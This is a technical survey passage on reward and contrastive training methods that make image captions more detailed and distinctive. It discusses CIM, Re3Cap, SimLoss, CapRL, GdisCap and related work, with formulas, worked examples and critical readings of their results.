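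*SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces an alternative that later work reuses. As in SPICE, a parser splits each caption into objects, attributes and relations. Objects and attributes are scored separately on precision, recall and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. For precision, the reference is supplemented with details that GPT-4o listed and people checked, so that a caption loses less for a correct detail the reference omits. For relations, a language model answers five questions per image from the caption alone. The two test sets each have 500 images with long references. Most images in COCO-LN500 show people, while most in DOCCI500 do not.

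### Cross-modal Identity Mapping: judging a caption by what it retrieves

Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Identity Mapping*, use retrieval to estimate how much information a caption has lost. They reason that a search with a detailed caption returns images that resemble one another, and a search with an accurate caption returns images that resemble the source image. Their method, CIM, turns this into a reward:

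1. The model samples five captions for a training image.
2. SBERT, a text-embedding model, compares each caption with the texts in a corpus of about a million image-text pairs and returns the five closest. This search compares text only with text.
3. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, converts the images belonging to those five texts, and the source image, into vectors of length 1.
4. With $v$ for the source image's vector and $v_r$ for that of the $r$th retrieved image, the caption's reward is

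$$R(I,c) = \Bigl\lVert \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5} v_r \Bigr\rVert + \sum_{r=1}^{5} \frac{\cos(v, v_r)}{2^{\,r-1}}.$$

5. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) updates the model. It subtracts the mean reward of the five captions from each caption's reward and divides by their standard deviation. The group's mean thus does the job that the greedy caption does in self-critical training.

The first term of the reward measures consistency and equals 1 if the five images have identical vectors. The second measures relevance to the source, with most weight on the top results, and can reach about 1.94.

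Suppose the source is a living room with a Persian rug. A vague caption retrieves assorted living rooms, a caption that mentions the rug retrieves rooms with similar rugs, and a caption that invents a piano retrieves rooms with pianos. With made-up but plausible similarities, the rewards might be:

| Caption | Similarity among retrieved images | Similarity to source | Consistency | Relevance | Reward |
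|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.26 | 2.03 |
| Mentions the rug | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 2.37 |
| Invents a piano | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.89 |

Consistency is as high for the invented piano as for the real rug, because that term ignores the source image. Only relevance separates them.

CIM requires less distinctiveness than the earlier retrieval rewards because it has no distractors. A caption that retrieves five near-copies of the source scores almost as well as one that retrieves the source itself, so the reward does little to train the captioner to tell near-copies apart.

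Jia and colleagues trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL families. The training images were the 6,500 COCO photographs in RefinedCaps, a dataset for which Zhang and colleagues had people correct and extend captions by GPT-4o. The reward needs no reference caption for the image in training, but it does need a large corpus of detailed texts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on DOCCI500:

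| Measure | Before CIM | After CIM |
|---|---|---|
| Object precision | 84.6 | 79.3 |
| Object recall | 55.0 | 67.0 |
| Attribute precision | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Attribute recall | 42.1 | 50.5 |
| Relation questions | 24.4 | 34.7 |

The model left out much less, but a larger share of the objects it named had no support, about 21% compared with 15%. Object precision fell for four of the six models on both test sets. Jia and colleagues suggest that a single reward for the whole caption steers training toward attributes and relations, where larger gains are possible. Another likely reason is that one false object in a long caption may not change which texts SBERT returns, in which case it doesn't lower the reward.

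Tests of the separate reward terms on COCO-LN500 agree with the piano example. Accuracy on relation questions rose by 0.9 points with consistency alone, by 17.4 with relevance alone and by 20.4 with both.

A bigger corpus also helped, presumably because it contains more images that nearly match a caption, as a bigger batch does for a retrieval loss. But a tenfold increase in added pairs, from about 100,000 to a million, raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on relations by only 1.7 points and its object F1 by only 0.4.

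### Re3Cap: using retrieved texts to rewrite the caption

GRPO can only reinforce captions that the model already samples. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Re3Cap*, show this limit with max@k, which estimates the best score among $k$ captions sampled for one image, using BLEU-4 on COCO-LN500. The model trained with CIM was well ahead of its base model at $k=1$, but it gained more slowly as $k$ grew and eventually fell behind. Training had improved the typical caption but made the captions less varied, much as CIDEr training does with short captions.

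Re3Cap therefore changes the captions that receive the reward. For each training image:

1. The model samples five initial captions.
2. OpenCLIP finds the three corpus images most similar to the source image. Separately, SBERT finds the three corpus texts most similar to each caption.
3. The method splits the retrieved texts into sentences and links any two sentences whose SBERT similarity exceeds 0.7. It then repeatedly deletes sentences with fewer than two links. The survivors are statements that recur across the texts.
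4. It compares the recurring statements from the two searches. Those found only through the image are probable omissions, and those found only through the caption are probable inventions.
5. A prompt lists what to keep, add and remove, and the model writes a refined caption.
6. A reward function scores the refined caption. This can be CIM or another reward, because the retrieval in steps 2 to 4 only guides the rewriting.

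If the texts for three similar living rooms all mention a fireplace and searching with the caption returns texts about pianos, the prompt suggests adding the fireplace and removing the piano.

In use, the model has to write a good caption without these hints, so the update trains it to produce the refined caption from the image alone. For each word, let $p_{\text{hint}}$ be the probability under the model that wrote the caption, with the hints in its prompt. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ be the same model's probability without the hints, and $p_\theta$ the probability under the model in training, also without them. With $A$ for the caption's advantage, its reward relative to the group, training maximises the average over words of

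$$\min\left(\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{hint}}}\,A,\;\; \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{hint}}}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}},\,0.8,\,1.2\right)A\right),$$

minus a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose "fireplace" has a probability of 0.6 with the hints and 0.1 without them, in a caption with a positive advantage. The word starts with a weight of 1/6, which compensates for the hints having made it six times as likely to appear. Once its unhinted probability reaches 0.12, the clip removes any incentive to raise it further in that update.

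Jia and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with Re3Cap under three rewards. These are the scores of Qwen2-VL-7B on COCO-LN500:

| Reward | Training | Object F1 | Attribute F1 | Relation questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 69.5 | 48.7 | 20.5 |
| None | Cross-entropy on RefinedCaps | 75.4 | 56.5 | 36.4 |
| CLIP similarity | GRPO | 69.0 | 53.4 | 26.5 |
| CLIP similarity | Re3Cap | 75.3 | 58.4 | 35.3 |
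| Zhang and colleagues' reward | GRPO | 76.8 | 57.5 | 30.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues' reward | Re3Cap | 77.8 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| CIM | GRPO | 75.8 | 58.2 | 38.7 |
| CIM | Re3Cap | 78.2 | 59.3 | 44.2 |

The hints helped under every reward, and most where the reward was weak at teaching relations. With the CIM reward, the image search alone raised accuracy on relations from 38.7 to 40.9, and the comparison between the two searches alone raised it to 42.7. The hints required little extra compute, about 216 GPU hours instead of 192 in one setting.

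The gains came from fewer omissions. Between the last two rows of the table, object recall rose from 72.2 to 77.7, while object precision fell from 80.9 to 79.6 and attribute precision also fell slightly. The lower precision is disappointing because the method was designed to identify invented details.

Newer models have less to gain from this training. For Qwen3-VL-8B on DOCCI500, accuracy on relation questions was 40.7 before training, 38.2 after GRPO with CIM and 42.6 after Re3Cap with CIM.

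The hints may work against distinctiveness. They consist of what the texts of similar images have in common, so they can suggest a fireplace that most such rooms have, but not the rug that sets this room apart. If the room has no fireplace, the hint is false, and only the reward and the model's own reading of the image can correct it. It is also unclear whether Re3Cap solves the narrowing that motivated it. In the max@k test, adding hints to the prompt without training produced better captions than the base model as $k$ grew, but the test did not include a model trained with Re3Cap.

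### SimLoss: comparing images before any words

SimLoss, the objective in *A Glance Is All You Need*, needs neither sampled captions nor a corpus. Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes an image and a prompt, and a small network converts the average of its internal state vectors into a vector $z_i$. A frozen embedding model converts the same image into a vector $e_i$. For a batch of $N$ images, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(e_i, z_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(e_i, z_j)/\tau)},$$

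where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates the right match from the others. It has the same form as Dessì and colleagues' discriminative reward, with the model's internal state in place of the finished caption. Every step is differentiable, so training needs no reinforcement learning. The training images come from COCO, without their captions.

A second version, for embedding models that researchers can only query, does sample captions. It uses GRPO with the cosine similarity between image and caption as the reward.

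The evaluation uses the 400 images of IIW-400, whose human descriptions average 171 words. Precision is the share of a caption's claims that GPT-4o accepts, and recall is the share of questions about the image that a language model can answer from the caption.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 78.8 | 60.0 | 348 |
| CapMAS pipeline | 84.7 | 60.0 | 190 |
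| SimLoss | 84.9 | 59.9 | 115 |
| SimLoss, GRPO version | 82.3 | 60.2 | 133 |

SimLoss was as precise as CapMAS and about 20 times faster. The loss was meant to make captions include more of the detail that distinguishes images, but recall hardly changed, so there is no sign that it did. The loss acts on the model's internal state, which can preserve a detail that the caption omits.

The shorter captions are still an improvement if they contain answers to the same questions with fewer false claims. Length alone doesn't explain the precision, because another trained model in the comparison averaged 164 words per caption but reached a precision of only 79.7. However, five of the eight SimLoss captions printed as examples stop mid-sentence, so a limit on output length may explain some of the brevity. More specific wording also introduced errors. Both versions described a driftwood moose as a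 deer, which models with more cautious wording avoided.

### Rewards for detail that never compare images

Other recent methods, such as *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025), reward detail directly. *CapRL* gives the caption to a language model that cannot see the image, asks it multiple-choice questions, and uses the share of correct answers as the reward. Xing, Dong and colleagues kept only questions that a vision-language model got right with the image and wrong without it, so that general knowledge would not be enough to answer them.

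GRPO with this reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average on a set of question-answering benchmarks from 39.9 to 48.3, equal to the 72-billion-parameter version. The benchmarks also test captions by asking a language model questions about them, so the training task was nearly the same as the test. Using a vision-language model's grades as the reward worked badly. One grader scored short captions higher, and training collapsed to the output ":description". The model padded its captions with irrelevant text when trained with another grader that favored long ones. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the question-answering reward to video.

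A caption can answer every question correctly and still contain invented details that the questions don't cover. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, found that the trained CapRL model scored 66.9 on correctness, slightly below its base model's 67.8. They also show correctness dropping late in training while the reward continues to rise. Their own reward therefore combines the share of questions that the caption answers with the share of the caption's claims that a judge model finds in the image. For Qwen3-VL-2B, it raised the question-answering average from 50.1 to 52.8 and correctness from 70.2 to 70.6.

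Both parts are necessary. On images containing text, the correctness reward alone cut question-answering accuracy from 50.2 to 40.5, presumably because captions can avoid errors most easily by saying less.

Zhang and colleagues had the model write a caption and then revise it. Their reward counts additions that match the reference caption and removals of things the reference doesn't mention, and it penalizes mistakes. Removing the penalty raised object recall on DOCCI500 by 1.6 points but lowered precision by 2.7 points. The method depends on references as thorough as those in RefinedCaps, because a true detail missing from the reference can count as a mistake.

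### Whether more detail makes a caption more distinctive

A true detail makes a caption more distinctive only if some similar image lacks it. A model could write 100 accurate words about the cushions, ceiling and lamps of a living room, and the caption might still fit another living room. CapRL gives the same reward for a question about the ceiling as for one about the rug, even if only the rug distinguishes the two rooms. CIM and SimLoss compare images, so they may favor captions that mention the rug.

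Jia and colleagues tested detailed captions of 7,349 photographs of cats and dogs from 37 breeds. Qwen3-VL-8B's captions included the species every time but the breed only 41% of the time, and InternVL3-8B's included the breed 19% of the time. Long captions can thus omit the word that would most narrow a search. When Jia and colleagues sorted the captions into groups of 100 by CIM score, the higher-scoring groups included the breed more often. This suggests that the reward favours distinguishing details, although a trend across group averages is weak evidence about any single caption.

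The evaluations of CIM, Re3Cap and SimLoss measure coverage and accuracy, not R@K, so they don't show how much the training helps a retrieval model find the right image from a caption. The usual R@K test would need changes to measure this. The original CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, or roughly 55 English words, so it would judge a long caption only by its opening. Gaur and colleagues' TrueMatch benchmark would be a better test than the usual pool of varied photographs, provided the retrieval model reads the whole caption and penalizes false details.

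## Contrastive training against wrong captions and similar images

Retrieval rewards score captions the model generates, whereas contrastive training initially used captions people had written for other images. The model learns to give these wrong captions a low probability while keeping the probability of the right ones high. Later methods replaced the random wrong captions with similar images, at first only in the reward and then also in the model's input.

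### Right and wrong captions for one image

Cross-entropy training raises the probability of an image's own reference captions but never compares them with the captions of other images. Dai and Lin (2017) added this comparison in *Contrastive Learning for Image Captioning*. They make two copies of a captioning model that has finished cross-entropy training, then freeze one and keep training the other. They train on positive pairs, each an image with one of its own reference captions, and negative pairs, each an image with a reference caption drawn at random from another image.

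For a caption $c$ and an image $I$, let

$$G(c,I) = \ln p_\theta(c \mid I) - \ln p_0(c \mid I),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the copy in training and $p_0$ the probability under the frozen copy. $G$ starts at 0 and becomes positive when training makes the caption more probable than it was. A logistic function turns it into a number between 0 and 1,

$$h(c,I) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-G(c,I)}},$$

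and training maximises the average of

$$\ln h(c,I) + \ln\bigl(1 - h(c',I)\bigr),$$

where $c$ is the right caption and $c'$ the wrong one. Each right caption appears with five different wrong ones.

Suppose the image is a living room, the right caption mentions its Persian rug, and the wrong caption is about two giraffes in a field. After some training, the values might be:

| Pair | $\ln p_0$ | $\ln p_\theta$ | $G$ | $h$ | Term in the objective | Strength of the next update |
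|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room, rug caption | −18 | −17 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 | 0.27 |
| Living room, giraffe caption | −40 | −42 | −2 | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.12 |

At the start, both terms are −0.69 and both updates have a strength of 0.5. The updates weaken as the probabilities of the two captions move in the right directions, so pairs that the model has already learned contribute less to training. Dai and Lin first tried the plain difference between the two probabilities. But a whole caption has a probability of only about $10^{-8}$, which caused numerical problems, and the plain difference gave easy pairs as much weight as hard ones.

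This method changes likelihood training and doesn't add a reward to CIDEr. It trains only on captions written by people, so the model doesn't need to sample captions and the gradient is exact. DiCO later used the same kind of log ratio between the trained model and a frozen one, but applied it to generated captions ranked by a CLIP-based score.

The objective needs both positive and negative pairs. On 2,000 validation images, the AdaptiveAttention model had a CIDEr score of 104.2 before contrastive training. The score rose to 105.9 with positive pairs only, fell to 60.3 with negative pairs only, and rose to 114.2 with both. The wrong captions are good English sentences, so a model that only learns to avoid them probably also gets worse at writing English, the danger Chaffin and colleagues later warned about.

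A better frozen model also helps. The score of Neuraltalk2, a weaker captioner, rose from 88.2 to 90.5 with a frozen copy of itself and to 95.6 with AdaptiveAttention as the frozen model. If the frozen model gives the right caption a higher probability than the model being trained, $G$ starts below 0 and the update for that caption starts above 0.5.

### Small gains on an unusual retrieval test

Dai and Lin tested distinctiveness by having each model retrieve 5,000 images from its own captions. These are the results for AdaptiveAttention, with CIDEr from COCO's test server, which has 40 reference captions per image for this score:

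| Measure | Before | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Own image ranked first | 0.10% | 0.32% |
| Own image in the top 5 | 0.96% | 1.18% |
| Own image in the top 50 | 11.76% | 11.84% |
| Own image in the top 500 | 78.46% | 80.96% |
| CIDEr | 100.4 | 102.9 |

The first row shows an increase from 5 to 16 captions, and the third shows an increase of four captions. On the server, CIDEr with five references per image rose by only 0.9 points, from 100.1 to 101.0. Dai and Lin do not explain why the gain on the validation images was so much larger.

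In this retrieval test, the captioning model itself ranked the images by $p(c \mid I)$. Contrastive training teaches the model to give captions a low probability for the wrong images, so the test should favour it, and the small gain is disappointing.

The scale of the scores is also puzzling. *Fine-Grained Image Captioning with Global-Local Discriminative Objective* followed the same procedure and found an R@1 of 50.8 and 66.4 for two ordinary captioning models. Those models were trained with CIDEr, which may explain much of the difference. A CIDEr-trained model often gives its own caption a probability close to 1 for the image it describes. The caption can rarely get a higher probability for another image unless the model writes the same caption for that image too. R@1 then mostly reflects how often the model repeats captions. The two models wrote different captions for 54% and 72% of the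 5,000 images, not far above their R@1.

### Why random wrong captions teach little

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Memory Attention*, object that randomly chosen mismatches are easy to distinguish. *Improving Reference-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Contrastive Rewards* likewise says Dai and Lin's wrong captions may be "too mismatched".

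The model would never have produced the giraffe caption for a living room, so lowering the caption's log probability from −40 to −42 doesn't change what the model writes. Yet the first update is as strong as it would be for a caption of a similar living room, because $h$ depends only on how far the trained copy has moved from the frozen copy.

A caption of another living room would be a more useful negative, but random sampling rarely provides one. If one training image in a hundred shows a similar living room, five random captions will include a caption of such an image only about 5% of the time. If that caption is "a living room with a couch and a table", it may also be true of the target. Training then lowers the probability of a correct description. Distinctiveness requires this, but the standard scores can penalise it.

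### Similar images and detailed words in the reward

The global-local objective again uses reinforcement learning and has two parts. The global part adds the hinge loss against each image's nearest neighbour to the batch-based retrieval loss described in an earlier section. The local part changes how CIDEr rewards individual words.

Instead of giving every word in a caption the same reward, as self-critical training does, the local part adds a bonus for detailed words that also appear in the references. It uses CIDEr's rarity weight $g_k$ for a sequence $k$ of one to four words. The reward for a word $w$ in a caption $c$ is

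$$R(w) = \mathrm{CIDEr}(c) + \sum_{k \ni w}\sum_j \frac{\min\bigl(g_k(c),\,g_k(s_j)\bigr)\,g_k(s_j)}{\lVert g(c)\rVert\,\lVert g(s_j)\rVert},$$

where $s_j$ runs over the reference captions and $k$ over the sequences that contain $w$ and have a weight above 5. The word itself also needs a weight above 1, or it gets only the ordinary CIDEr reward. Leaving aside the adjustment for caption length, a weight above 5 means that the sequence occurs in the references of fewer than one image in about 150. The limit for single words is about one image in three. "In the grass" is rare enough to qualify as a phrase, for example, but "in" and "the" are too common to earn the bonus.

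Suppose a sampled caption has a CIDEr of 1.20 and the baseline caption has 1.25. Ordinary training would make every sampled word less probable because the difference is −0.05. If "hydrant" gets a bonus of 0.40, its difference becomes +0.35 and it becomes more probable, while "a" still becomes less probable. The comparison is slightly arbitrary because the method subtracts the reward of whichever word is in the same position in the baseline caption.

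The researchers tested both parts on the same two captioning models, an older one and a stronger one.

| Training | CIDEr, older | Different captions, older | R@1, older | CIDEr, stronger | Different captions, stronger | R@1, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr only | 103.1 | 2,713 | 50.8 | 117.0 | 3,589 | 66.4 |
| With global part | 104.0 | 3,040 | 61.7 | 117.9 | 3,612 | 74.5 |
| With local part | 107.2 | 2,765 | 53.6 | 121.0 | 3,448 | 68.8 |
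| With both | 107.7 | 3,140 | 62.1 | 121.1 | 3,797 | 76.2 |

The global part accounts for most of the gain in retrieval, and the local part for most of the gain in CIDEr. At every setting of the two thresholds in the paper, the local part reduced the number of different captions the stronger model produced. This makes sense, because a word gets the bonus only if a reference caption contains it, and the calculation uses no other images. The word "hydrant", for example, is rare in COCO but doesn't help distinguish one photograph of a hydrant from another.

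More than half of the local part's gain in CIDEr seems to come from rewarding each word separately. A simpler version gave each word a bonus equal to the change in CIDEr from adding it to the sentence, with no special treatment of rare phrases. This version reached a CIDEr of 105.9 with the older model and 119.3 with the stronger one.

Another control was meant to test whether CIDEr merely gives rare words too little weight. It replaced the natural logarithm in the rarity weight with a base-2 logarithm, which multiplies every weight by about 1.44. This factor cancels out when CIDEr divides by the lengths of the vectors, so the control left the reward unchanged and in effect repeated the baseline. Its CIDEr scores differed from the baseline's by 0.3 points for the older model and 0.2 for the stronger one, which gives a rough idea of the variation between training runs. The global part's 0.9-point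 difference is larger, though two repeats are not many.

The R@1 figures are also inconsistent. An R@1 of 76.2 means about 3,812 correct retrievals, but the model wrote only 3,797 different captions, and R@1 can't exceed the share of different captions. Either the two figures must come from different sets of captions, or R@1 must use a looser rule for counting retrievals.

Using both parts about doubled the training time per batch, from 0.32 to 0.70 seconds, although most of the extra time is spent computing similarities and word weights, which could be done in advance. In one failure the paper lists, the model mentioned only the man in a photograph of a man and a dog on a surfboard, omitting the detail that would best identify the image.

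### Giving the captioning model the similar images

In all these methods, the captioning model receives one photograph and learns about other images only through the training signal. GdisCap, by Wang and colleagues, gives the model five similar images along with the target, in training and in use. VSE++ finds these images by matching their reference captions to the target, as it does for CIDErBtw.

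An object detector first finds about 50 regions in each image, and the encoder turns each region into a vector. GdisCap then decides how much attention each region of the target should get:

1. For each target region, it finds the most similar region in each of the other five images, by cosine similarity.
2. It averages the five similarities and reverses the sign, so that an unusual region scores higher.
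3. A softmax converts the scores of all the target's regions into positive numbers $D_j$ that add up to 1.
4. The decoder receives each region's vector multiplied by $\omega D_j + b$, where training sets $\omega$ and $b$.

If the couch in a living room has an average similarity of 0.88 to its best matches and the Persian rug has 0.30, then $D$ is $e^{0.58} \approx 1.8$ times as large for the rug as for the couch. The constant $b$ keeps some attention on the couch, since a caption usually has to mention common objects too.

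Attention alone doesn't make the decoder use different words, so GdisCap adds two losses. Both use the target image's distinctive words, which appear in none of the similar images' reference captions. One loss raises the probability of these words in the caption, and the other trains a classifier to predict them from the weighted regions. Each is a quarter the size of the main loss, which is cross-entropy in the first stage and the CIDEr reward in the second.

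The 2025 successor, *Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Memory Difference Encoding and Attention*, makes three changes. It encodes the six images both together and separately, then subtracts one result from the other to bring out what is particular to the target image. It uses CLIP to score how well each distinctive word fits the image, so that one writer's odd word choice counts for less. It also applies the extra attention only to reference captions with a low CIDErBtw.

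The table shows CIDEr and DisWordRate, which is the share of distinctive words that the captions use. M² Transformer is a variant of the Transformer that connects the encoder and decoder differently.

| Captioning model | DisWordRate: original, 2021, 2025 | CIDEr: original, 2021, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, cross-entropy | 16.8, 19.5, 19.7 | 111.7, 107.3, 107.1 |
| M² Transformer, cross-entropy | 16.4, 18.7, 18.8 | 111.8, 109.8, 109.8 |
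| Transformer, CIDEr training | 14.7, 16.5, 17.0 | 127.6, 127.0, 126.9 |
| M² Transformer, CIDEr training | 17.3, 18.5, 18.7 | 128.9, 127.5, 127.2 |

The drop in CIDEr is small after CIDEr training, at no more than 1.7 points. But DisWordRate counts the words that the extra losses promote, so it probably overstates the method's benefit.

Human judgments provide a more independent test. In the six-image test from an earlier section, people chose correctly for 61.9% of the M² Transformer's captions, 68.2% of GdisCap's and 69.5% of its successor's. The paper reports that the advantage over the earlier models is statistically significant, but the significance test seems to treat different people's answers about the same caption as independent. GdisCap also receives a group of similar images as input, probably the same ones the participants saw, while the ordinary model receives only the target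 image.

The 2025 paper added its components one at a time, which helps to show whether the model needs the similar images after training. With the CIDEr-trained M² Transformer, training in groups and the distinctive-word loss, which both use the similar images only during training, raised DisWordRate from 17.3 to 18.3. Comparing regions across images added 0.1 points, and limiting this to distinctive references added another 0.3. With cross-entropy training, the comparison added 1.3 points. So for the better captioning models, most of the measured gain doesn't depend on having similar images available after training.

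### Harder groups and a reward for using them

A group of similar images is useful only if the target is hard to tell from the rest. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Reference-based Distinctive Image Captioning* that images in GdisCap's groups often share a type of scene but few objects. In one group of bathrooms, only the target contains a towel, so "a bathroom with a towel" identifies it without any comparison. GdisCap also allows each image in only one group, which makes this worse by sometimes forcing unrelated images together.

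Mao and colleagues build their groups in two stages. They first use CLIP to select 500 captions that fit the target image but belong to other images. A parser then extracts objects and attributes from the human captions of the target and of each candidate image, and the candidates are ranked by how many they share with the target. The method takes the images ranked third to seventh, since the top two may contain exactly the same things as the target. The average overlap within a group rises from about 3.7 objects and attributes to 4.9.

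Their model, TransDIC, pairs each region of the target with the most similar region in each of the five other images. Attention layers combine these five regions, and further layers incorporate the result into the target region's representation. A couch in the target is therefore compared with five other couches, which can help the model identify that the target's couch is red. TransDIC is trained with only the usual cross-entropy and CIDEr stages and has no loss for distinctive words.

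The 2023 paper added a contrastive reward. The model writes one caption $c$ with the real similar images and another, $c_m$, after the method has masked or replaced some of them. With $S$ for a weighted sum of BLEU and CIDEr, the reward for $c$ is

$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; S(c_m) - S(c) + \beta\bigr).$$

The penalty is zero only when the caption written with the real images scores at least $\beta$ higher than the other caption. The idea is that a model that makes good use of the similar images should do worse without them.

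| Model | CIDEr | DisCIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, target image only | 127.3 | 98.7 |
| GdisCap | 125.8 | 96.6 |
| GdisCap with contrastive reward | 127.0 | 98.1 |
| TransDIC | 132.0 | 102.2 |
| TransDIC with contrastive reward | 132.4 | 102.4 |

DisCIDEr was meant to capture distinctiveness as well as accuracy, but it hardly separates the two in this table. Its score is between 76.8% and 77.5% of CIDEr in every row, and the share is highest for the ordinary Transformer. TransDIC matches the reference captions better, but these scores don't show that it favours their distinctive parts. Five experts also compared captions from the Transformer and TransDIC for 100 images. DisCIDEr matched their majority choice for 64 images, DisWordRate for 62 and CIDEr for 58, so none of the three metrics is reliable for judging a single caption.

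Some of TransDIC's accuracy may come from how Mao and colleagues chose the groups of similar images. They used the target image's own reference captions, even for test images. If all five similar images contain a motorcycle, the people who described the target probably mentioned one too, and the model can learn to use this clue. With GdisCap's groups, which don't use the target's captions, TransDIC's CIDEr was 130.8. This is 1.2 points lower than with the original groups but still 3.5 above the Transformer, so the clue can't account for the whole gain.

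The contrastive reward encourages comparison less than its name suggests. Suppose the caption written with masked images scores 95 and $\beta$ is 4. The caption written without masking then loses reward for each point it scores below 99 and gains nothing for scoring above 99. For a given image, this amounts to a capped extra reward for BLEU and CIDEr. That is consistent with the COCO results, where BLEU-4 rose from 39.3 to 40.3 but DisCIDEr rose by only 0.2. Masking regions at random worked almost as well as masking the most relevant images, with a DisCIDEr of 102.3 compared with 102.4. Gains were larger on the smaller Flickr30k, where CIDEr rose from 65.1 to 69.1 and DisCIDEr from 41.4 to 44.4.

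### What a group costs in use

A captioning model that takes a group of six images as input has to process all six to describe one. GdisCap's successor also encodes all six together, so its attention layers handle about 300 regions instead of 50 and compare 36 times as many pairs. The extra computation is easier to justify for a photo album or a page of search results, where the similar images are already available and each needs a caption.

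To caption a single new photograph, the system first has to search a stored collection. GdisCap's search requires a captioned collection. Mao and colleagues' second stage can't run on a new photograph because it requires human captions of that photograph.

The caption can also change with the group, which isn't always desirable. Wang and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a blind pedestrian who needs to know the colour of a traffic light. If the reference captions of even one similar image mention a red light, "red" no longer counts as distinctive for the target, although the pedestrian still needs to hear it.

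## Favouring reference captions that do not fit similar images

A captioning model can also learn from similar images without receiving them as input. In *Compare and Reweight*, Wang and colleagues find similar images once, before training, and use them to decide how much weight to give each of an image's reference captions.

Ordinary training gives equal weight to an image's five reference captions, though some would fit many other images. For each of the 5,000 test images, Wang and colleagues picked the most and least distinctive references using CIDErBtw, which measures a caption's average overlap with the reference captions of similar images. Together, the most distinctive references contained 6,506 different words, and the least distinctive contained 3,681.

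### Weights for the reference captions

If $v_i$ is the CIDErBtw of an image's $i$th reference caption, the weight of that caption is

$$w_i = \lambda_w - \alpha_w \frac{v_i}{\max_j v_j}.$$

Wang and colleagues set $\lambda_w$ to 1.5 and tried values of $\alpha_w$ from 0.25 to 1.25. With $\alpha_w = 0.75$, the four human captions they print for the first living room get these weights:

| Reference caption | CIDErBtw | Weight |
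|---|---|---|
| A living room with a big table next to a book shelf | 53.5 | 0.95 |
| The large room has a wooden table with chairs and a couch | 40.2 | 1.09 |
| A living room decorated with a modern theme | 54.2 | 0.94 |
| A living room with wooden floors and furniture | 73.0 | 0.75 |

The weights only roughly indicate which caption would help someone find the room. Mentions of the book shelf and the "modern theme" get about equal weight, though a book shelf is much easier to look for. One caption may have the highest weight partly because it doesn't use the phrase "a living room", which is common in the captions of similar images. A reference caption with a spelling mistake or a wrong detail would also overlap less with those captions and gain weight.

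In the cross-entropy stage, each reference caption's loss $L(c_i)$ is multiplied by its weight:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L(c_i).$$

In the CIDEr stage, the weights go inside the average over references that makes up the reward for a generated caption $c$:

$$\tilde{R}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathrm{CIDEr}(c, c_i).$$

Weights of this size change the reward only slightly. In the simplified case from the first section, adding one writer's rare word to the candidate lowered its average similarity from 0.45 to 0.36. That writer's caption would need about 1.8 times the weight of each of the others for the addition to raise the weighted reward, but the largest ratio in the table is 1.45. With these weights, mentioning a detail that only one person noticed therefore lowers the reward by less, but seldom raises it.

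### A penalty on the generated caption

Wang and colleagues also subtract the generated caption's own CIDErBtw from the reward:

$$R(c) = \tilde{R}(c) - \alpha_r\, \mathrm{CIDErBtw}(c),$$

with $\alpha_r = 0.4$ in the 2020 experiments. For the first living room, "A living room with a couch and a table" has a CIDErBtw of 141.5, and "A living room filled with wooden table and a large window" has 68.5. The penalties are 56.6 and 27.4 points, so the second caption gets the higher reward unless its weighted CIDEr is more than 29 points lower.

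The penalty serves a similar purpose to a retrieval reward but doesn't require running a retrieval model during training. However, like CIDErBtw itself, it favours invented details, which only the CIDEr part of the reward discourages.

### Most of the CIDEr gain came from the cross-entropy stage

Wang and colleagues added the three changes one at a time to a Transformer trained on CIDEr:

| Training | CIDEr | CIDErBtw | R@1 | R@10 |
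|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, then CIDEr reward | 125.1 | 86.7 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| Weights in cross-entropy only | 127.4 | 84.4 | 24.6 | 68.7 |
| Weights in both stages | 128.1 | 84.7 | 24.5 | 69.0 |
| Weights in both stages, and the penalty | 127.8 | 82.7 | 26.5 | 71.3 |

The weights raised CIDEr by 3 points, and three quarters of that gain came from the cross-entropy stage. Adding the weights to the CIDEr reward, which they were meant to correct, barely changed CIDErBtw or R@1. The penalty improved retrieval more but lowered CIDEr by 0.3 points. The weights alone raised R@1 by only about 1.3 standard errors, treating the two sets of captions as independent, while all three changes together raised it by about 3.6.

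The penalty works better with unequal weights. With the penalty but equal weights, R@1 was 25.3 and CIDEr was 125.4. R@1 peaked at $\alpha_w = 0.75$ and fell to 24.5 at $\alpha_w = 1.25$, where CIDEr was 125.0. But if $\lambda_w$ stays at 1.5, raising $\alpha_w$ also lowers the average weight, which shrinks the CIDEr part of the reward and makes the penalty relatively stronger. In the living room example above, the average weight is 1.5 at $\alpha_w = 0$, 0.93 at 0.75 and 0.55 at 1.25. Some of the apparent benefit of unequal weights may therefore come from a heavier penalty.

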